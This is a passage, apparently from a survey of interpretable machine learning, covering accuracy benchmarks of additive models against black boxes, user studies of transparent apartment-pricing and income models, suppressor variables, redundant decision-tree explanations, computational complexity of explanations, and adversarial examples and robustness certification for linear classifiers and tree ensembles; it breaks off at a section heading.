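- *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 datasets. The EBM had the highest mean AUC at 0.9188, followed by two popular versions of boosted trees, LightGBM at 0.9174 and XGBoost at 0.9168. Most of the EBM's advantage came from 16 synthetic datasets. Working backwards from the published averages, the three are within about 0.002 of one another on the real data, with LightGBM slightly ahead.
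- *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) set a margin of 0.005 in advance and found that the EBM was no worse than any competitor by that standard. In one of its tests, the EBM scored 0.8430 and the best black box 0.8440. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while that black box needed 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

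A transparent model may not match a black box. In one comparison described earlier, the black box's AUC was 0.017 higher. The choice among interpretable methods can matter too, according to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compared 16 of them with one another on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula) were reliably the best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, there was no stable ranking, and the properties of a dataset gave little help in choosing a method. The sparsest models also took much longer to train.

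The black boxes have improved in the meantime. *TabArena* (2025), an ongoing benchmark for tabular data, rates methods by Elo, the chess system that scores players by whom they beat. On its 2025 leaderboard, tuned neural networks and boosted trees were close together at the top. By 2026 the leaders were tabular foundation models, which are networks pre-trained on many tables that take a new training set as input and predict from it directly. In the developers' own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) had an Elo of 1,866, compared with 1,631 for the previous version. *TabAbax* (2026) ranked 99 methods on the benchmark's 51 datasets and placed another pre-trained network, Kumo-Tabular, ahead of TabPFN-3.5.

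So an additive model that matches boosted trees no longer necessarily matches the best black box. Elo ratings exaggerate the practical difference, since a method that wins every comparison by 0.001 gets the same rating as one that wins by a large margin. The cardiovascular audit did include two tabular foundation models, and the EBM performed comparably, but they were from earlier generations and the audit used a single health survey. Rudin's claim that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes on structured data was well supported for the black boxes of a few years ago. It needs testing again against current ones, ideally on data with many interacting inputs.

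### Readable models that stay secret

A company may avoid a readable model because competitors can copy it. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) try to remove that obstacle in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*. By "transparent" they mean open to outsiders, so their title describes a model that its owner can read but the public can't. American law entitles people to a specific explanation when a lender refuses them credit, and each honest explanation reveals part of the model. Someone who submits enough invented applications can use the decisions and explanations to train a close copy.

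The Faithful Defense method reveals as little as possible while still giving a true reason. It applies to models made of if-then rules, where the lender refuses any applicant who satisfies at least one rule. An explanation is faithful if it includes every condition of a rule the applicant satisfied, and it may also include other true facts about the applicant. In one example, the lender's rule is "income below 5K", and the explanation is "income below 5K and age 20 or under". The extra condition hides that the lender refuses everyone with that income, whatever their age.

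The algorithm chooses the extra conditions by looking for a short explanation that fits as few people in the training data as possible. When an old explanation fits a later applicant, the algorithm reuses it, so an attacker learns nothing new. Zhong and colleagues tested the method against three kinds of attacker and report that it protected the model effectively.

This complicates the case against black boxes. Rudin had criticised COMPAS for its secrecy and argued that publishing a score would push its designers to use better inputs. A lender that uses Faithful Defense can still inspect its own model, but applicants and journalists see only fragments that an algorithm has selected to reveal little.

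The paper defends the extra conditions by noting that one could split the rule into two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for people over 20, without changing any decision. The explanation would then be a complete rule of the new model. The paper also proposes telling applicants that there may be other reasons for the refusal. That is logically sound, but applicants want to know what to change. A 20-year-old given this explanation might reasonably wait until she turns 21 and apply again, and the lender would turn her down again because her age did not affect the decision.

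## What people understand when they are shown a transparent model

Caruana's team found the dip in the asthma curve because they already knew about the problem, could see every graph and were looking for errors. Most people who use a model see one case at a time, with a prediction and perhaps the weights behind it, and have to decide whether to accept the prediction. Inspection helps them only if they read the model correctly and act on what they read, and researchers can test both.

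### Pricing apartments with the formula in view

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants guessed what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. One version of the model had two inputs:

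price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these terms and added six inputs, such as total rooms, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. Both versions explained 82% of the variance in prices.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had either the two-input or the eight-input model, with its weights either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000 (with one exception, described below). The four groups therefore received the same advice and differed only in what they could see of the model behind it, so differences in their behaviour can't be due to one model being better.

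Each person practised on ten apartments and learned their real prices, then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction m, and gave their own estimate of the price. The team calculated three quantities:

- Simulation error, |m − uₘ|, where uₘ is the person's guess at the model's prediction.
- Deviation, |m − uₐ|, where uₐ is the person's own estimate of the price.
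- Prediction error, |a − uₐ|, where a is the actual price.

Simulation error comes close to a direct test of Lipton's simulatability, and it was far lower for the clear two-input model than for the other three. The gap was about 0.9 of a standard deviation, calculated from the published test statistic. But people didn't follow this model any more closely than they followed the opaque eight-input one (p = 0.5). Their own estimates were worse than the model's, so they would have done better on average by copying it. They reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-input model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates didn't reflect this, and the difference in confidence disappeared when the team repeated the experiment.

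Seeing the model's weights helped people predict its output only when there were two weights. The group that saw all eight guessed the output less accurately than any other group, including those that saw no weights. It also departed furthest from the model's advice and made the largest prediction errors. The team had not predicted this pattern, but it appeared in both of the first two experiments.

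### One bedroom, three bathrooms

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a bad prediction. The team had read the weights and noticed that $350,000 per bathroom would produce silly prices for a small apartment with too many bathrooms. Apartment 11 was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms. The two-input model priced it at $1.19 million, and it had sold for $649,000. (This is the exception mentioned above, since the eight-input model gave a lower price.) Apartment 12 was an invented one-bedroom with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the formula prices at

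3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

People who had a model set higher prices for these apartments than people who had none. For apartment 12, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The published version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports an average estimate of $1.48 million in the clear two-input group, compared with the model's rounded price of $1.5 million.

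The effect is real but modest. Based on the published analysis of variance, visible weights brought people about $37,000 closer to the model's price, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth to match typical American homes, found the same effect, at about a third of a standard deviation. People with hidden weights also priced apartment 12 too high, but by slightly less.

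The evidence from apartment 11 is harder to interpret. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights made significantly larger prediction errors on it, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's. Those two results are hard to reconcile, because an estimate that lies between the true price and the model's price gets closer to the model's price as it moves away from the true one. On ordinary apartments, the display hardly affected accuracy. The largest gap between any two of the four groups in the second experiment was $4,000, about 3% of the average price.

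### Why the weights got in the way

In the third experiment, 1,000 new people priced all twelve apartments before they heard that there was a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise. This allowed the team to calculate the weight of advice,

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the first estimate and u₂ the revised one. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.4. There was again no significant difference between the clear two-input model and the opaque eight-input one. Telling people that the predictions came from a human expert made no difference either. But the harm had gone: people who saw the weights now corrected the two bad prices as well as everyone else.

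The team had two explanations. One was overload, since someone busy with the numbers in the formula may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. The other was anchoring, since in the first two experiments people's guesses at the model's output stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates. People who could see the weights could calculate a guess like $1.5 million, while those who couldn't tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout and so guessed lower.

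The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, so participants had no guess of their own to anchor on. It used only the two-input model, with 800 people and two invented apartments, the second of which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Visible weights again made participants do worse, by a little over a third of a standard deviation for each apartment, so anchoring on one's own guess can't be the whole explanation. However, half of the participants saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and among them there was no significant difference between visible and hidden weights.

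Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues rightly take this as support for overload, but the message contained both a note about the strange layout and a request to consider it when making predictions. Someone who had already noticed the bathrooms, but accepted the price because the formula seemed to justify it, might have responded to the request. The experiments recorded estimates and confidence ratings, but not what people noticed, so they can't separate the effects of the note and the request.

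The team also lists reasons not to generalise too far. It tested one kind of model in one domain, on laypeople who earned a flat fee however well they guessed. People with the two-input model could see six facts that the model did not use, and may have thought it crude. The eight-input model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms. This compensated for the correlation between total rooms and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but it may have looked like a mistake.

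A pilot for the third experiment showed one benefit. People who had used the clear two-input model on earlier apartments gave initial estimates for new ones that were closer to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen. They had apparently learned what a bathroom and a square foot were worth, which is useful for ordinary apartments.

### Data scientists and additive curves

Laypeople paid a flat fee may be poor test subjects for models meant for professionals. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested people who build models for a living. Caruana is a co-author, which makes the study's criticism of how people read additive models more credible, and its findings in favour of those models perhaps a little less so.

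Kaur and colleagues first watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company work with census data from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000. Six of them had an explainable boosting machine, the type of additive model used in the pneumonia study. The other five had a black-box model made of boosted trees, along with SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. The two models were about equally accurate. The researchers had planted faults in the data, of the kind that data scientists meet in their work, and asked questions that should have exposed those faults.

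| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Education recorded in two columns, which share the credit | 3 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer entered under three names | 1 |

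Spotting the first two problems depends more on general caution than on reading a graph. The researchers planted the other four in the data, and participants caught them only a quarter of the time. For the age fault, the researchers changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which produced a sharp spike in predicted income at that age. This closely resembles the heart-rate fault that Caruana's team had found in the pneumonia records. One participant with the additive model saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

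A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience used the same data and models. Participants read the additive model's graphs more accurately than SHAP's, with more confidence and less mental effort. The researchers sabotaged some graphs by swapping the names of the inputs, so that the least important input appeared to be the most important. Participants who saw the additive model's sabotaged graphs doubted them more than those who saw SHAP's. This is an advantage over one post-hoc method, though the survey compared two software packages, each with its own style of graph.

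The other results are worse. Although everyone had a tutorial, only 1.9% could accurately describe the score on the vertical axis of the curves. (For the additive model, it is the contribution to the log odds, as in the pneumonia example.) Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score in graphs of a single prediction. About half of the participants didn't understand the scores at all, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. The sabotage reduced people's confidence in the model but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants rated its readiness highly.

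More experienced participants read the graphs better and were less willing to deploy the models. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it shows only a correlation, but it suggests that some of the failures come from inexperience. Inexperience can't explain all of them, because some transparent models are easy to misread even when the reader gets the arithmetic right.

### A large weight on an input unrelated to the outcome

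In 2014, Haufe and colleagues argued that a linear model may need to put a large weight on an input that has nothing to do with the outcome. Statisticians call this input a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest case. Suppose we want to know a signal s but can only measure

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

where d is a nuisance unrelated to s. The linear rule x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so a reader who judges importance by the size of the weights would rate the two inputs equally, even though x₂ contains only the nuisance.

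*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a medical version, in which the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women. In the invented numbers below, the disease raises the marker by 10 and is equally common in both sexes.

| Patient | Marker, x₁ | Normal level for the patient's sex, x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman | 20 | 20 | 0 |
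| Sick woman | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Healthy man | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Sick man | 40 | 30 | 10 |

A marker reading of 30 indicates disease in a woman but not in a man. The rule x₁ − x₂ classifies all four patients correctly, while the best rule using the marker alone classifies three correctly. But anyone who reads the weight of −1 on x₂ as a fact about the disease will conclude that being male protects against it, even though half of the men and half of the women in this table are sick.

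The irrelevant input can have a much larger weight than this. If the nuisance affects x₁ five times as strongly as it affects x₂, the rule that recovers the signal is x₁ − 5x₂, in which the irrelevant input's weight is five times as large in magnitude as the relevant input's.

Unlike in the example of arrests and convictions, only one pair of weights recovers the signal here, and training will produce it given enough data. The natural reading of those weights is still wrong, even though the model is correct and the weights are exact.

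Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction, which *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) sets out. It replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

For the four patients, the marker's covariance with the output is 25. The normal level, which is the suppressor, has a covariance of 0 with the output, so it gets no credit. The same paper finds that two other standard checks can still credit a suppressor. One of them, permutation importance, measures how much worse the model performs when an input's values are shuffled.

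The 2021 paper goes too far in saying that examples like these refute the common belief, which it attributes to Rudin among others, that linear models are easy to interpret. The weight of −1 correctly describes what the model does with x₂, because raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, while the covariance shows whether x₂ is related to the disease. Mistaking either one for the other could do harm. For example, an auditor who deleted x₂ because its covariance was zero would make the model misclassify one of the four patients.

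### Tests on a tree path that make no difference

Decision trees appear to avoid these difficulties because the tests leading to an answer serve as its explanation, although some of those tests may have no bearing on the answer. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) examines this flaw.

The lender's tree described earlier has the flaw. It refuses anyone with more than two late payments and approves the rest if they have a debt ratio of at most 0.5 or at least eight years of history. Consider an applicant with one late payment, a debt ratio of 0.6 and five years of history. The path to her refusal reads:

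- two or fewer late payments
- debt ratio above 0.5
- less than eight years of history

The first item is irrelevant, because the tree refuses everyone with a debt ratio above 0.5 and less than eight years of history, however many payments they have missed. If she had ten late payments, it would have refused her at the first question. Yet a letter that copied out the path would list her good payment record among the reasons for turning her down.

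If she had ten years of history instead, the tree would approve her. This path also has three tests, but here the debt ratio is irrelevant, because the tree approves everyone with two or fewer late payments and at least eight years of history. Two of the tree's four paths therefore contain an unnecessary test, even though the tree is small enough to memorise. The tests have to come in some order, and one that matters for some applicants may come before the one that determines this applicant's result.

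An earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), gives a quick way to find such tests. The method deletes one test from a path and checks every path that leads to the opposite answer. If each of those paths still contradicts at least one of the remaining tests, the remaining tests guarantee the answer and the deleted test was redundant. In the refusal above, deleting the test for late payments leaves "debt ratio above 0.5" and "less than eight years". One of the two paths to approval requires a ratio of 0.5 or less, and the other requires eight years or more, so both remain impossible. The running time grows at most with the square of the tree's size, so a computer can do this for very large trees.

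### How much work it takes to answer a question

Removing redundant tests one at a time leaves a list that can't lose any more items, but there may still be a shorter list that uses different inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding the shortest list is hard. The paper notes that people constantly call linear models and trees more interpretable than deep networks without a definition that would let anyone prove it. It proposes that, for a given question about a prediction, one class of models is more interpretable than another if a computer needs fundamentally less work to answer the question.

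They considered models with yes-or-no inputs and four questions. A points rule with invented weights shows what the questions mean. A lender approves an applicant if

3 × job + 2 × home + 1 × guarantor ≥ 3

where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Take an applicant who has all three.

- What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? Start with the input that helps her most. Without the job she has 3 points and still gets the loan. Without the job and the home she has 1 point and doesn't. The answer is two changes.
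- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision? The job alone gives her 3 points, whatever the other inputs are.
- Does a proposed set of facts guarantee the decision? The guarantor alone doesn't, since it gives only 1 point.
- How many of the possible applicants would the lender approve? Five of the eight. All four with a job qualify, and so does the one with a home and a guarantor but no job.

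The first three questions stay easy for a linear rule with thousands of inputs, because it is enough to sort the inputs by how much they support the decision. The last question is hard because it amounts to counting the ways to pack items of different weights into a knapsack without exceeding a limit, a problem known to be hard.

Barceló and colleagues prove the following for the three kinds of model. "Fast" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

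| Question | Decision tree | Linear rule | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the answer | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that guarantees it | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Whether a given set guarantees it | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Number of possible inputs that get a yes | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. For a coNP-complete problem, the same is true of a counterexample. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and would remain hard even for a machine that could solve NP problems instantly. They believe that counting problems in the class #P are even harder.

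Most of the table supports the usual opinion. Networks are never easier than trees or linear rules, and they are strictly harder than both on the first three questions. The first question, finding the smallest change that reverses an answer, is also the one behind stability certificates. But finding the shortest reason for a tree's answer is NP-complete, even though anyone can trace the path, and exact counting is as hard for a linear rule as for a network. Trees and linear rules can't be ranked against each other, since each is easier than the other on one question.

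The result for linear rules is less bad than it looks, because counting is fast when the weights are small whole numbers, as in the points tables that Rudin recommends. For any weights, a computer can quickly approximate the count to any desired accuracy. Under standard assumptions, neither is true of networks. A lender could in any case run the rule on its past applicants, which would probably be more informative than a count that treats every combination of inputs as equally likely.

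All the hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers, so comparing shallow networks with deep ones requires a finer scale of difficulty. Barceló and colleagues use such a scale and show, assuming its levels are really distinct, that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided that the weights don't have too many digits. Their result doesn't establish whether it is harder for networks with 7 layers than for networks with 6.

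Combining simple models can remove this advantage. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that all four of these questions are strictly harder to answer for groups of decision trees than for single trees, and that SHAP values are strictly harder to compute. For groups of linear models, the first three questions are strictly harder than for single ones. Counting and computing SHAP values are already hard for a single linear model unless its weights are modest whole numbers, so the gap appears only under that restriction. An additive model without pairs avoids this problem even though it is built from many trees, because with yes-or-no inputs each of its curves has only two points, which makes the model a linear rule.

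It is debatable how far these results apply to human understanding. They concern the worst case in each class, so a particular network or tree can still be easy, as the network with two hidden units described earlier is. They cover explanations of single predictions, not the behaviour of the whole model. They also measure how easily a computer can extract an answer for a person to read, so a linear rule with 4,000 inputs counts as highly interpretable, although no one could hold it in mind. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they don't offer the definitive notion of interpretability, and that the ranking depends on which questions one picks.

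### Whether better displays and training would help

Someone who favours transparent models could reply that the models did not cause these problems. The apartment screen was cluttered, the data scientists had a short tutorial, and a competent designer would leave redundant tests out of a refusal letter.

The reply holds for tree paths, because software can remove the redundant tests before anyone sees them. It also explains much of the apartment results, since the harm disappeared when people saw a warning in red or gave their own estimates first. But in the fourth experiment, people who saw the weights and the warning did only about as well as people who saw the warning alone, so the better display gave the clear model no advantage over the black box. An alarm for unusual cases needs only the inputs, so a lender could add the same alarm to a black box.

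Training is a more promising answer for professionals, because experience was linked to accuracy in the survey. It would need to go well beyond a tutorial, since one participant with four years of machine-learning experience looked at sabotaged graphs of an additive model and reported no problems.

Better displays and training in statistics can't reveal suppressor variables to someone who has only the model, because the covariances that expose them come from the data. A journalist or a defendant who has every weight of a published linear rule, but no records to run it on, can't calculate those covariances. The company would also have to release the data, or at least a summary of how the inputs vary together.

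In the apartment study, inspecting the model nevertheless clearly worked for the researchers. They looked at the weight on bathrooms, saw that the model would misprice a small apartment with three bathrooms, and built their test around that case. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The researchers had time to study a single number and wanted to find a weakness, whereas their participants had twelve apartments to price. They therefore suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, flagging unusual cases, and collecting people's own estimates first. They still see uses for visible weights, such as letting policy makers check whether a sentencing model uses race, or giving field workers a rule they can apply by hand.

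## Linear classifiers and decision trees under attack

Barceló and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly find the smallest change to an input that reverses the answer of a linear rule or a single decision tree. These models are therefore the easiest to certify, but they can still be easy to fool, because that change can be very small.

### The certificate for a linear classifier

Write the score of a linear classifier as z = w·x + b, where w·x is short for w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and suppose that the classifier answers yes when z is above zero. As with the lender's rule earlier, changing every input by at most r can shift the score by no more than r times the sum of the absolute weights, so the answer can't flip as long as

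r < |z| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The bound is exact. To drag a positive score down as far as possible, an attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by r and raises every input that has a negative weight by r, and this flips the answer as soon as r goes above the bound. (If the inputs have a limited range, some of these moves may be impossible, and the true safe distance is then larger.)

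A linear classifier for images of 28 × 28 pixels, each between 0 and 1, has 784 inputs. If the absolute weights average 0.05, they add up to 39.2. A score of 4, which logistic regression would convert to 98% confidence, is then safe up to r = 4/39.2, or about 0.10. An attacker who can move each pixel by slightly more than a tenth of its range can reverse the answer.

Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. If every weight has size 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.10 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.14. The attack shifts it by 4 because all 784 changes push the score in the same direction.

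Adding inputs can shrink the radius. Suppose the classifier gets another 784 inputs with the same average absolute weight. If their contributions to the score cancel out, z stays at 4 while the sum of the absolute weights doubles, so the radius halves to 0.05. If the new inputs are copies of the old ones, z doubles too, and the radius stays at 0.10. The radius shrinks when new inputs increase the sum of the absolute weights by a larger proportion than they increase the score. In a typical mixed case, where contributions are as often negative as positive, the score grows with the square root of the number of inputs, while the sum of the absolute weights grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A hundred times as many inputs then cut the radius to about a tenth.

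### Telling 3s from 7s

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The model misclassified 1.6% of the digits, and 99% after they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that most increased its error. They note that people can still read the altered digits easily, because each pixel mostly records whether there is ink.

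In the invented example above, a change of 0.25 lowers the score from 4 to 4 − 0.25 × 39.2 = −5.8. The classifier goes from 98% confidence in the right answer to 99.7% confidence in the wrong one.

They call their attack the fast gradient sign method. It works on any model for which one can calculate how the training loss J, a measure of error, responds to each input:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here η is the change to the image, ε is its size, and ∇ₓJ, the gradient, lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The method uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a deep network this only approximates the worst attack, because the gradient changes as the image does. For logistic regression the gradient is a multiple of the weights, so the method produces exactly the worst attack described above. One pattern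 of changes works against every 3 and its reverse against every 7, and anyone who can read the weights can write that pattern down.

The certificate holds for this classifier and measures its weakness exactly. The certified radius is below 0.25 for nearly every digit that the classifier gets right.

A neural network trained only on clean images did little better. On all ten digits, with the same ε, the ten-way version of logistic regression got 99.9% of the attacked images wrong and a small neural network got 89.4% wrong, though a better attack might have found more errors in the network. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on attacked images as well as clean ones, its error under this attack fell to 17.9%. A linear classifier can't adapt in the same way, because resisting attack requires an output that stays nearly flat around each training image and changes somewhere in between,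 and a linear score changes at the same rate everywhere.

### Whether linearity is to blame

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded more broadly that deep networks are easy to fool because they are too linear. Engineers build networks from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges because such parts are easier to train. An attack designed for linear models should therefore work on networks too. The team used one to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, by shifting each pixel by one grey level out of 255.

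The argument would also explain why an image that fools one model often fools another, since models trained on the same task learn similar weights. When a network and a linear classifier both misread an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. If the argument is right, it is a problem for advocates of transparent models, because each input to a linear rule has the same effect everywhere, which makes the rule readable but also vulnerable to attack.

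Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, think the argument fails even for linear models, because the score usually grows in proportion to the number of inputs. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added a little noise and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling either one on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger one had over 50 times as many inputs.

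They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. Training gives the left half weights near zero and the right half roughly equal weights. If the left-hand weights were exactly zero, the certificate would give a radius of 0.5 for every image, despite the 10,000 inputs. To change the classification of a black image, an attacker would have to turn its right half light grey, and a person would then also say that it belongs to the other class.

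Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary between the classes can tilt until it lies very close to the data. Data barely vary in some directions, so training does little to determine how steeply the score should change along them, and the boundary can tilt a long way in such a direction without reducing accuracy. For example, every defendant got the same score under "0.2 × arrests" as under "0.5 × arrests − 0.6 × convictions", two of the rules discussed earlier. But the absolute weights add up to 0.2 in the first rule and 1.1 in the second, so the second rule's certified radius is less than a fifth of the first's. Tanay and Griffin found that penalising large weights during training keeps the boundary from tilting this far, although too strong a penalty reduces accuracy.

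They also rightly point out that the attacked 3s and 7s are visibly altered, and that the changes resemble an average 3 minus an average 7. A change of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, whereas a change of one level fooled GoogLeNet. The larger change doesn't excuse a 99% error rate on legible digits, but it suggests that the two failures may have different causes.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly on deep networks. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. According to the paper, the linear explanation predicts that an image and its attacked version lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the direction of attack crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. The paper says this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption, which is a little strong,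 because an image can cross many boundaries while the network's slope hardly changes.

Later proofs partly support the linear view. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that, for most networks with random weights and narrowing layers, most inputs x have another input at a distance of roughly ‖x‖/√d that gets a different answer, where ‖x‖ is the length of x and d is the number of values in it. A linear rule with random weights and no offset behaves the same way. For an image with 784 values, this distance is of the order of 1/28 of the image's length. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step along the gradient is enough for random two-layer networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends this to deeper ones. Trained weights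 aren't random, so these proofs show only that networks are typically vulnerable before training.

Other researchers look for the cause in the data or in how networks store information. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can erase or reverse. Using them makes a model more accurate but easier to fool. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

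Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that networks are vulnerable because they pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In small models, changing either the packing or the robustness changed the other. In a standard image network, they showed only that training for robustness changed the packing. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the work of Ilyas and colleagues by arguing that training on attacked images makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack. It still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

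The packing explanation doesn't apply to a linear classifier, because it has no hidden layer. The formula for the radius accounts for every successful attack, so there is little else to explain. It is still uncertain how far the linear case is a guide to networks.

### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

A decision tree has no slope, so the gradient method can't be used to attack it, but it is easy to certify. Each leaf (the end of a branch) covers a box, which is a range of values for each input. The lender's tree from earlier has four leaves. Suppose an approved applicant has no late payments, a debt ratio of 0.4 and ten years of history. We can compare changes in different inputs by measuring each change as a share of that input's range, taken here as 10 late payments, a ratio of 1 and 40 years.

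| Late payments | Debt ratio | Years of history | Answer | Change needed to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | Any | Any | Refuse | 0.3 |
| 2 or fewer | 0.5 or less | Any | Approve | None |
| 2 or fewer | Above 0.5 | 8 or more | Approve | Irrelevant (same answer) |
| 2 or fewer | Above 0.5 | Under 8 | Refuse | Just over 0.1 |

Reaching the last box requires the debt ratio to rise by just over 0.1 and the history to shrink by just over two years, or 0.05 of its range. The attacker can change every input at once, so the distance to the box is the larger of the two changes. The nearest refusal is just over 0.1 away, so the approval holds as long as no input changes by more than a tenth of its range. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the computation needed for this check grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

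Random forests and boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, which makes certification much harder. The attacker needs one leaf from each tree, chosen so that the leaves' boxes share at least one point and their outputs add up to the wrong answer. Ten trees with 16 leaves each give about a trillion combinations of leaves.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that no fast method for evading tree ensembles works in every case, unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". For 13 conditions, they build 13 small trees, each of which outputs 1 if its condition holds and −13 if it fails. The outputs add up to 13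 if every condition holds, and to at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any condition fails. A method that could always find an input with a positive total when one exists could therefore also solve 3-SAT.

Additive models without pairwise terms avoid this difficulty, because their trees merge into one curve per input. The attacker can choose each input separately, so adding up the worst value of each curve within the attacker's reach gives the exact worst case needed to certify a prediction. A tiny change can matter most at the sudden jumps that tree-built curves sometimes contain, such as those near round-number blood pressures in the intensive-care data.

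For ordinary ensembles, Chen and colleagues rely on the fact that if every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, the whole group shares a common point. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so they can search for groups of leaves in which every pair overlaps. That is still slow for hundreds of trees, so they merge a few trees at a time and assume the worst about how the groups combine. The resulting radius is guaranteed to be safe but may be smaller than the true one. On a physics dataset, their method took 1.3 seconds per example, compared with 68 minutes for the exact method, and certified 79% of the true radius.

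Exact checking matters because attacks on trees can miss the smallest changes that cause errors. For ordinary boosted trees on MNIST, a general-purpose attack found errors at an average change of 0.070 per pixel. The exact calculation, which covered 50 of the 500 images, gave an average of 0.011, or about three grey levels. Relying on the attack would have made the model seem about six times as robust as it was.

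### How fragile ordinary trees are

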